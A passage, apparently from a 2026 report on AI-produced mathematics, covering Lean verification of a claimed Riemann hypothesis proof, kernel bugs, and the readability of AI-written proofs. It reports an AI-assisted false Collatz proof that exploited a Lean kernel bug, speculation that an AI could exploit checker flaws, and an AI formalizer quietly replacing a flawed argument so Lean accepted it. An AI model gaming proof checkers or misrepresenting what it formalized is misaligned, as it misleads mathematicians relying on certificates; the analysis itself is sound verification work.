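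David Loeffler and Michael Stoll wrote the formal statement and described it in a refereed paper, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before there was a proof to fit it to. An early version still had a gap. The zeta function goes to infinity at 1 and has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version takes an arbitrary value at 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a clause-by-clause reading of the statement, recounts that Loeffler's first version did not exclude *s* = 1, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value is about −0.977, so excluding *s* = 1 makes no difference.

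#### Compilation

Compiling a Lean project runs Lean on all of its files, so the kernel checks every proof in them. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends confirming that the build includes the file with the main theorem, since a project can compile without errors while leaving that file out.

The practical obstacle to checking a proof this way is its size. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because a Lean file can run programs while it compiles and could in theory delete the user's files.

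Alpöge's code has 175,187 files. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, publicly logged his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He finished compiling the code without errors at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people had compiled it by the next day and obtained identical copies of the raw proof.

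#### The theorem that the code proves

Lean code can compile and still prove less than it seems to. Its author may have used the word `sorry`, which Lean provisionally accepts in place of a missing proof, or added an axiom that assumes the hard part. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says the list should contain only three standard ones. A `sorry` appears in the list as an extra axiom. Sutherland found that the Riemann hypothesis proof depends on only the three standard axioms.

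Users can extend Lean with their own notation and commands, so a file could change the meaning of a theorem that still looks right. The manual recommends different precautions for "honest" and "malicious" proofs, and it puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone first writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data that cannot run code. Outside the sandbox, it then checks that the exported theorem is exactly the one in the trusted file and passes the proof to the kernel. Comparator's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, warns users not to compile the suspect code beforehand, because the code could tamper with the trusted file.

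For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote a trusted file that imports only Mathlib. Sutherland confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files used in his build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored library. On the evening of 20 November, comparator was still running, but a second program with its own method of matching statements had already confirmed the theorem. The joint statement the next day reported that the two programs agreed.

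#### Bugs in the checker

All of this relies on the kernel, and kernels can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. Lean accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof was invalid and exploited a bug in the kernel. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported. The false proof had also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed.

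Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubted that second checkers were worth having. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) he said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compared using one to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, after a breakdown, that it doesn't run either. Two days later de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in computer security had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. The system was deliberately searching for bugs, so Paulson's observation about past practice may still hold. But the results show that a second kernel can stop errors that the first misses, provided both are up to date.

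Lean's developers have since added kernels with a stronger guarantee. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes one, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. Claude also wrote a formal proof that con-leche can never accept a contradiction, as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradiction. The proof covers mistakes in the kernel's code and possible flaws in Lean's logic, but not the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler bug would have to affect both languages to make both kernels accept an invalid proof.

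De Moura says con-leche is "not bulletproof", because the software used to build and run it may contain bugs. The proof of its consistency also depends on the official kernel, which checked it and has had bugs of its own. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore go slightly too far when they write that the two kernels come with a proof that they "cannot accept a false proof". The remaining risk is small, since a false theorem would have to exploit matching faults in several programs.

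The checks of Alpöge's proof went as follows.

| Kernel | What distinguishes it | Outcome for the Riemann hypothesis proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | The standard checker | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Written independently, in Rust | Accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| lean4lean | Follows the official kernel closely | Accepted all files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
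| con-leche | Has a consistency proof | A newer version accepted the whole proof in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| con-ron | Rust translation of con-leche | An older version could not process one definition; by 21 November con-ron had checked the proof |

Claude contributed to the Riemann hypothesis proof, to con-leche and to Sutherland's checks, which he ran with Anthropic's coding tool. Those checks alone would therefore be less independent than the table suggests. But the official kernel and nanoda are older and have human authors, and many other people repeated the checks on their own machines.

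On the day of the release, before the joint statement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that past kernel bugs had allowed proofs of 0 = 1. He thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses to prove something false, but he saw no sign that this had happened and bet that the proof would stand. Breitner, who has followed the problem closely, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

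### Whether the certificate covers the generalized hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original hypothesis to a larger family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these functions to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, where each number is 4 more than the one before. The joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis.

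Alpöge's code has five main theorems, two about the zeta function and three about Dirichlet L-functions, and Sutherland's log shows that all five passed the machine checks. The generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH) therefore has the same support from machine checking as the original. Sutherland specifies that "GRH" here covers only Dirichlet L-functions, because some mathematicians use the name for larger families of L-functions.

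The statements have different backing on Buzzard's first question. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement about the zeta function over a long period, whereas the three statements about L-functions came with Alpöge's release. Together with the zeta statements, they make up about twenty lines that a person has to read. Artificial Wasteland tested the L-function statements by removing one condition at a time. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. They need this condition because some L-functions have zeros with real part 0, which would make the statements false.

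### What a certificate leaves out

A Lean certificate applies only to the formal theorem and its formal proof. Most AI results of 2026 also came with a paper in English, and readers may assume Lean has checked the paper's argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why that assumption can be wrong.

They start with a school-level example, the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. This is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, which equals −1 when *x* = 0, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it, so someone could wrongly conclude that the original argument was correct.

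In autoformalization, an AI system usually drafts a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, submits it to the checker, and revises it until the checker accepts it. No step tests whether the Lean proof still follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in a major result that OpenAI announced in September: the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI published a long paper and Lean code. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation *Nφ* = *F*, where *F* is a known function of two variables, *N* measures the rate of change in a fixed direction, and *φ* is the unknown. The lemma bounds *φ* and its first *m* derivatives in terms of *F* and its first *m* + 4 derivatives. The closest theorem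 in the Lean code needs *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*, so it is weaker.

The difference comes from the method. Both proofs break *F* into waves and need a sum over all the waves to be finite. In the paper, the terms of the sum shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, which is enough in two dimensions. In the Lean proof, they shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires another derivative. Bastounis and colleagues also examined a bound on the effect of pressure. There the Lean code proves a different inequality, with an additional quantity, by a substantially different argument.

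They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. OpenAI had described the code as a formalization of "the results presented in" the paper, which is accurate for the main theorem but not for these two steps. An extra derivative would matter little to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down, but it could matter a good deal to someone who uses the paper's lemma elsewhere, because Lean has not checked the lemma in that form.

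Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do in every case. This argument concerns the worst case among all possible mathematical texts, so it is little evidence of how well AI systems translate an ordinary paper. Their comparison of actual code with an actual paper is better evidence. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to make a similar comparison for Anthropic's proof. The code follows the broad strategy of the published proof, but some intermediate results are narrower than those in the papers or use different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated revealed an error in either version.

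The record of retractions supports trusting Lean on whether theorems are true. Aaronson noted in November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been withdrawn. Three of those were papers from OpenAI's October release, which Buzzard says had a sign error. Retractions are weaker evidence about the arguments in the papers. If a certified theorem is true, a mistake in its written proof is no reason to withdraw the result, and readers may have less reason to look for mistakes.

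Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Riemann hypothesis release avoided this problem because it had no written proof to compare with the code. Mathematicians will still want a written proof. An AI system could translate the code into English, but Bastounis and colleagues warn that someone would then have to check that the English matches the code, which is the same problem in reverse. The certificate of 21 November would not cover the English version, so readers would have to check it in the usual way.

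## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the closest test so far of Tao's warning. The verified proof settles what Quanta Magazine calls "the most prominent open question in mathematics". Whether it fits the rest of the warning depends on how well anyone can explain it.

### What the hypothesis means for prime numbers

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number *x*, about one whole number in every ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, that is about one in 14. Adding up these proportions for the numbers up to one million gives an estimate of about 78,630 primes. The true count is 78,498, so the estimate is about 130 too high.

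Mathematicians have known since 1896 that the percentage error of this estimate shrinks towards zero as *x* grows. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the size of the error itself, which the Clay Mathematics Institute calls "the deviation from the average". It implies that the error never gets much larger than √*x*, which is 1,000 when *x* is one million. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that this is the best possible bound on the error.

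In 1859, Bernhard Riemann published an exact formula that uses the zeta function to count the primes up to *x*. The formula starts with a smooth estimate and adds a correction for each nontrivial zero of the zeta function. As *x* increases, each correction rises and falls like a wave, and its height grows roughly like *x* to the power β, where β is the real part of the zero. If β is always ½, as Riemann conjectured, every wave grows roughly like √*x*. A zero with a larger real part would eventually produce much bigger errors in the estimate. When *x* is a trillion, for example, √*x* is one million, but *x* to the power 0.9 is about 63 billion.

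The generalized hypothesis extends this to primes grouped by remainder. Of the odd primes below 100, 11 leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and 13 leave remainder 3. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that, under this hypothesis, the count in every such group also stays within about √*x* of its estimate.

Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". All of these became theorems without anyone having to read Alpöge's proof. To that extent Timothy Nguyen is right that people can use a theorem as a black box.

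### How Alpöge worked with Claude

Alpöge is a number theorist and was a junior fellow at Harvard before he joined Anthropic. As a student he secretly planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the work took about six weeks, from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's large release, to 16 November.

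According to Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Riemann hypothesis*, OpenAI's release included two proofs of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts have since unpacked them. In another part of the release, Alpöge recognised a version of a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969. This version lacked one ingredient, called multiplicity, and much of the following six weeks went into finding a substitute.

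Quanta Magazine reports that almost all of OpenAI's results came from a simple prompt, whereas Alpöge used his expertise to guide Claude through repeated attempts. He said he was trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified "toy setting", and he found the real problem that most resembled that setting. From then on, he said, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", working out the technical details and proposing steps that astonished him.

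Much of the proof uses automorphic forms, which are unusually symmetric functions. Alpöge wrote that he had "little mastery" of the more advanced kinds. To describe the parts in which Claude was the expert, he paraphrased a summary that Claude had written, and he warned that his paraphrase "might make zero sense".

Nearly everything known about this division of labour comes from Alpöge, and Claude drew up the timeline. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so he had reasons to praise it. But his admission that he did not understand parts of his own proof is more credible, since it did nothing for his reputation as a mathematician. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) could not tell how much of Alpöge's success with AI came from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power, and supposed that both contributed.

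### Why he released only code

Alpöge finished late on Sunday night, 15 November, and messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to ask whether he could announce a result. He held the proof back for several days and called the timing "horrible", which Quanta Magazine takes as a reference to Anthropic's recent stock-market flotation. He said he alone was responsible for the decision not to wait longer.

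Alpöge could have published a written version, but he thought it would be wrong to post something so long and unreadable. Claude began its first theorem by observing that a real number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½. Alpöge promised to do his best to understand the argument, speak about it and "write it properly".

Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one did not fully understand. Persiflage disagreed and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. He argued that Conrad's objection belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Now, he said, a proof and its author's understanding "are clearly two quite different things." He compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in a vast library and takes it off the shelf so everyone can try to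 read it. After a reader objected, he conceded that the comparison gave Alpöge too little credit.

Alessandro Masullo, whose doctorate Conrad had supervised, released a 940-page claimed proof of the generalized hypothesis on the same day. He had written it without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety volunteers and their AI agents put the manuscript into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Masullo presumably understood his argument, though it did not prove the theorem, while Conrad had a correct proof that he could only partly explain.

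Persiflage's reply argues persuasively against throwing the proof away, but Alpöge could also have waited to publish it. Luke Sernau's much shorter version, with a guide for readers, followed only five days later. The gap between proof and explanation on 20 November was therefore partly due to when Alpöge chose to publish.

### How long the proof is

The original code has about 17.4 million lines in total, according to Jay's (2026) report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Sernau gives about 15 million, presumably because he leaves out blank lines. His figure of 76,000 lines for the compact edition leaves out both blank lines and comments. With those included, the compact edition has about 113,000 lines, roughly 1/150 the length of the original.

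The page counts are less reliable. On 23 November, Alpöge said on X that his figure of more than 250,000 pages for the written version had been a "joke" and that the text ran to about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He explained that he could not produce anything readable anyway, so he had used the Lean code to make the text as long as possible. At 20 pages a day, reading 60,000 pages would still take more than eight years.

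With 60,000 pages, there would be about 290 lines of Lean per page of text, rather than the 70 implied by 250,000 pages. Neither ratio is a real de Bruijn factor, because Alpöge generated the text from the code and padded it on purpose. For the same reason, neither page count helps much to predict how long a proper written proof will be. Jay used the 250,000-page figure to estimate that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The same calculation with 60,000 pages gives about 310.

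According to Jay, volunteers who analysed the original code found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of it, or a little over a million lines. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including many established theories that Mathlib did not yet contain. The volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting everything the main theorems did not use, but this removed only about 8 per cent, and they never got the reduced version to compile. Only one of the roughly 175,000 files contained any comments.

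### The strategy of the proof

Alpöge describes the argument as a "descendant" of Stepanov's. Stepanov found an elementary proof of a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis. André Weil had first proved this counterpart around 1940 with much more advanced methods. It concerns equations between remainders. Take *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1, where *x* and *y* are remainders on division by 5. There are 25 possible pairs, and the two sides should agree for about one pair in five, so we would expect about 5 solutions. There are 8. Weil's theorem implies that, for equations of this type and a prime *p* in place of 5, the number of solutions differs from *p* by at most 2√*p*, which is about 4.5 when *p* is 5. As with the primes, the error is no larger than roughly a square root.

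#### Multiplicity

Stepanov limited the number of possible solutions by constructing a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, so there can be at most *d* solutions. To lower this limit, he made each solution a repeated zero. For example, (*x* − 2)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at 2, which counts as three of the *d* zeros allowed. If a polynomial of degree 12 has a zero of multiplicity 3 at every solution, there can be at most four solutions.

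Raising the multiplicity also raises the degree, so a higher multiplicity is not always better. Ignoring constant factors, a multiplicity of *m* leaves an error of about *m* + *p*/*m*, which is smallest when *m* is the square root of *p*. This is why the result contains a square root. If *p* is 10,000, a multiplicity of 100 gives an error of 200, while multiplicities of 10 and 1,000 both give 1,010.

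It is hard to do the same with whole numbers. A polynomial has a zero of multiplicity 3 wherever the polynomial and its first two derivatives are all zero, but a whole number such as 12 has no derivative. Alpöge wrote that multiplicity over the integers would correspond to "something like differentiating whole numbers".

#### Chains of theta lifts

He and Claude replace multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta function is an infinite sum such as 1 + 2*q* + 2*q*⁴ + 2*q*⁹ + …, in which the exponents are the square numbers. It has hidden symmetries, and mathematicians can use it to convert one automorphic form into another that has different symmetries but still carries information about the first. This conversion is called a theta lift. They can lift the new form again, and each lift in the chain replaces one unit of multiplicity.

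Claude suggested that the chain should have about √*x* lifts, a line that Alpöge thought would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The number matches Stepanov's best choice, and Alpöge said it could hardly have been anything else. Presumably the surprise is that anyone could control such a long chain. It would have about a thousand lifts for primes up to one million, and its length grows without limit as *x* does.

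#### From divisibility to primes

The proof gets from the lifts to the primes by extending an idea that Pafnuty Chebyshev used in the nineteenth century. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 objects from 20. This number must be a multiple of 11, 13, 17 and 19, because those primes appear in the numerator of the formula, 20 × 19 × … × 11, and nothing in the denominator cancels them. The product of those four primes therefore cannot exceed 184,756. In general, if every prime in a set must divide the same fairly small positive whole number, the set cannot contain too many primes.

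In Alpöge and Claude's proof, each lift forces extra divisibility by the primes that stay prime in a larger number system. If we allow numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−1, for instance, then 3, 7 and 11 stay prime, but 5 splits into (2 + √−1)(2 − √−1). Where Chebyshev used a single number, the proof uses a kind of volume calculated from a large family of automorphic forms. One part of the argument shows that this volume is small if there are too many primes of the right kind, and another shows that it cannot be too small, much as a positive whole number cannot be less than 1. The gain grows in proportion to the number of lifts and the loss grows with the square of that number, which leads to a chain of about √*x* lifts.

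The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has mapped the whole argument in an illustrated atlas, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026). The divisibility argument puts an upper limit of about √*x* on a weighted excess of primes over long ranges of *x*. If a zero had a real part greater than ½, its wave would at some point push the excess above that limit, so no such zeros exist. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part ½, so none has a real part less than ½ either. Number theorists already understood these last two steps well. The hard part is proving the limit, which also requires results about Galois representations and other parts of modern number theory.

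On the day of the release, Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist in France, wrote that the proof "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years", according to Quanta Magazine. The neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this breadth in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, using Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had the widest spread, equivalent to 12 equally represented fields, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps crossed from one field to another. These figures are only a rough guide, because the sorting relied on the names of files and results, and Zador warns that he is not a mathematician.

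Zador also compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that the computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The comparison doesn't fit Alpöge's account well. Claude may have searched widely for the tools to complete each step, but the overall plan came from an analogy with Stepanov's method, which a number theorist can recognise and explain.

### What experts say they understand

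On 20 November, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), Tao ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, can break down in finite time. It came with a paper that people can read. A similar proof for the Navier–Stokes equations with no external force ranked second. Its paper was "technically human-readable" and its strategy was broadly clear, but someone still had to write it up professionally. The Riemann proof ranked last because it existed only in Lean.

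Alpöge was an author of all three, and he and his co-authors used AI heavily in each, so AI use alone does not explain the ranking. Tao notes that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a path experts already expected, which was to find an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. The Riemann proof combined far more material in a way nobody had anticipated, and it had no paper. Tao expected that digesting it would take some time, but added that "at least we have a human author to communicate with".

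McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, more bluntly, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Lean and Mathlib communities had already certified the proof, so he was not questioning whether the theorem is true. According to Torres, Scott Aaronson thought that distilling the proof's ideas would take years.

On 1 December Jack Thorne, a Cambridge number theorist who works on some of the theories the proof draws on, gave a talk at the university. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre. In the spring Tao's test of success had been whether someone could give a talk about a result and take questions. Thorne, who is not the proof's author, gave his talk less than two weeks after its release, but a specialist can describe a proof's strategy well before being able to answer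 questions about every step.

### Attempts to shorten and explain it

By the end of November there were several shorter or more readable versions, most of them written with AI.

| Version | Length | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original code, 20 November | About 17.4 million lines | The complete proof, with almost no comments |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | A route to the Riemann hypothesis that depends on thirteen unproved statements |
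| Sernau's readable edition, 25 November | About 300,000 lines of code | The complete proof, with explanatory notes and a reading guide |
| Sernau's compact edition, 25 November | About 76,000 lines of code | The complete proof, kept as short as possible |
| Rubinstein's outline, late November | 45 pages | An outline of Sernau's shorter proof |
| Adriazola's account, late November | 73 pages | A readable account that lists the steps it takes on trust |

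Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had the first version of his guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), ready the day after the release. He wrote it with Claude and two other AI tools. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory, and Rubinstein is explicit that it proves none of them outright. A reader can therefore see how the hypothesis would follow from those statements, but has to rely on Lean for the part that mathematicians had been unable to prove.

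Sernau's editions are complete proofs and passed the machine checks. Jay reports that the shorter code compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer, compared with 21 hours on a powerful rented machine for the original. That makes it much easier to experiment with, for instance by removing a condition and seeing which steps fail. Alpöge had predicted that people would soon simplify the argument massively, and he was right about the length. But the compact edition is not necessarily easier to read. The readable edition is four times as long because it is arranged for human readers.

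Within ten days the AI company Axiom had also applied the method to the "extended" Riemann hypothesis for whole families of number systems, McBurnett reports, although this result still depends on three published theorems that the project has not put into Lean or otherwise proved. Tao counts using a result in new work as part of digesting it. An AI company can apparently do some of that before mathematicians have absorbed the original proof, so later results may no longer be good evidence that people understand the earlier ones.

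### Tao's forecast

According to Zador, Tao said on a podcast in October 2026 that AI still could not tackle the Riemann hypothesis and that solving it would take something beyond current AI. He reportedly thought people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Zador paraphrases these remarks and does not name the podcast, so Tao may have used more cautious wording. If Zador's account is accurate, Tao's forecast turned out to be wrong about five weeks later.

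Many others were wrong too. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s as of July, and around 2035 just before the announcement, according to Mowshowitz. He notes that some of them rarely update their predictions. When asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, Claude answered 0.05 per cent.

Zador also reports that Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Zador notes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. Its use of theta lifts in place of Stepanov's multiplicity looks like the kind of connection Tao described. Tao may therefore have been largely right about what a proof would require and wrong about how soon AI could help find one, but his warning did not depend on this forecast.

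### How much of the warning came true

A verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared three months after Tao's essay, and on the day of its release even its author could not explain all of it. This was the separation of proof from understanding that Tao had described. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, goes further and denies that such a result is a proof at all.

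The claim that no human understands the proof well enough to explain it is only partly true. Alpöge can explain why he looked to Stepanov, what stood in the way and what replaced multiplicity. Rubinstein and Naskręcki have explained how the main inequality leads to the theorem. But at the end of November no one fully understood how the proof establishes that inequality. Buzzard's remark is fair if knowing why the theorem is true requires understanding that part.

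Having a human author also helps less than it would with an ordinary proof. People can ask Alpöge about the plan, but to explain the steps he left to Claude, he may have to consult Claude, as anyone else can, and check its explanations against the code. Still, Alpöge knows which analogies guided the work and which attempts failed. Tao wants authors to record this information, and the finished code leaves it out.

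Tao's warning was also about the number of such proofs. The Riemann hypothesis proof is unusually likely to be explained because so many mathematicians want to understand it. Within days, more than a hundred volunteers were working on the code, and Anthropic assigned staff to rewrite it. Few of the 372 open problems in OpenAI's October release are likely to receive that much attention.

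## Why AI-written proofs are hard to learn from

Unlike Alpöge's proof, most AI results of 2026 came with a paper. But mathematicians have found many of these papers hard to learn from, because a reader needs more from a proof than correct steps.

A well-known puzzle shows what else a reader needs. If two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cannot cover the 62 squares that remain. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 30 squares of that colour remain and 32 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each.

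This is a complete proof, but a good teacher would add to it. They would start with the main idea, which is to count colours. They would point out that the hard step is thinking of the colours at all, since the puzzle would be the same on a blank board. They would mention that colouring also settles many other tile puzzles. They would also explain that counting the squares doesn't work, because 62 is exactly twice 31.

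An author could instead spend a page proving that 64 − 2 = 62 and that opposite corners are the same colour, then mention in half a sentence that each domino covers one square of each colour. Every line would be true, but a reader would learn little that helps with the next puzzle.

### Polished sentences and natural friction

Tao finds that proofs written by current AI systems have almost flawless spelling, grammar and formatting, but tend to dwell on trivial points and rush past, or even obscure, the newest and most interesting part of the argument. They also frequently leave out the overview and the links to earlier work. Tao had raised the problem at Stanford in May. *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, by apoorvapanidapu, a student who was there, gives the example of a deep inequality that takes up no more space than an obvious simplification. A mathematician might have pointed out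 where else the inequality could be useful.

AI-written proofs also usually lack an account of what failed. Tao calls AI tools "quite opaque" about how they solve problems, particularly when a company keeps a model's workings secret. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that OpenAI published its prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs in its October release. For the rest, a mathematician who wants to extend a result can't tell whether the obvious route failed or the model never tried it.

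Tao also complains that a proof can be "too slickly written". When people write up a hard argument, they usually leave signs of their trouble, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma (an intermediate result), a change of notation, or a paragraph clearly rewritten several times. Tao calls this "natural friction". It shows readers where to slow down, and he considers it one of the main ways mathematicians pass on the unwritten knowledge of their field. He distinguishes it from artificial friction, such as typos and disorganisation. Too much polishing by AI can remove both kinds, leaving a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from".

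Tao's example is a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain. The essay reproduces a page of it, covered in notes by Tao's "much younger (and very frustrated) self". By struggling through such papers, Tao came to understand how Bourgain thought, and he eventually began to seek them out.

This is the experience of one exceptionally able and persistent reader, and it doesn't show that difficulty is useful in itself. Thurston believed that his own hard-to-read papers had helped to empty his field. Tao benefited from the effort because he learned a way of thinking he could reuse. Readers would benefit in the same way from struggling with an AI-written proof only if the ideas were in the difficult passages.

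In Cohn's experience, AI solutions are often "cryptic, messy, ad hoc, poorly motivated", with elaborate calculations and unnecessary complications. He says they may be correct and may contain important new ideas, but going through them carefully can be exceptionally unpleasant and slow. He adds that human work often passes through a similar stage, but authors try hard not to leave it there.

The two descriptions are compatible if Tao is mainly describing the prose and Cohn the mathematics. A model can write polished sentences about an argument that nobody has cleaned up. The polish may even make the problem worse, because it makes an unfinished argument look finished, which a messy human draft doesn't do.

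Reactions to OpenAI's October release varied widely. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted Melissa Lee of Monash University, whose senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called two of the solutions "deeply creative" and recognised one of his own techniques in them. He already knew that technique, but most readers would have had to find it in the text.

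### What the First Proof referees found

The First Proof project provides more systematic evidence, because it asked experts to review a fixed set of AI solutions. It began in February 2026 with an informal batch of ten problems that anyone could try. Some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*. For the next batch, the organisers ran the tests themselves and recruited referees.

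For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems then had 24 hours to solve all ten without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls AI models many times and checks their work. Tao was a senior member of the UCLA team.

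In June, thirty experts refereed the resulting 39 solutions. One system produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault. At least two experts reviewed each solution, without knowing which system had written it. The possible grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The top two counted as a pass. Seventeen solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

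A solution could pass even if it was badly written. The editors asked referees to give most weight to correctness and not to grade a correct and comprehensible solution below minor revisions, "however bad the exposition or citations". The referees' written comments are therefore a better guide to the exposition than their grades.

The comments support Tao's diagnosis. Abouzaid and colleagues report a "recurring theme" of AI solutions treating routine parts in meticulous detail but glossing over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". In one solution to a combinatorics problem, a harness even justified that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. A solution to another problem was clear until the crucial step, where referees found only a vague paragraph and irrelevant citations.

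In that last case the proof was incomplete, which is a more serious fault than poor exposition. A valid step explained too briefly makes a proof hard to learn from, but if the step doesn't work, the result hasn't been proved.

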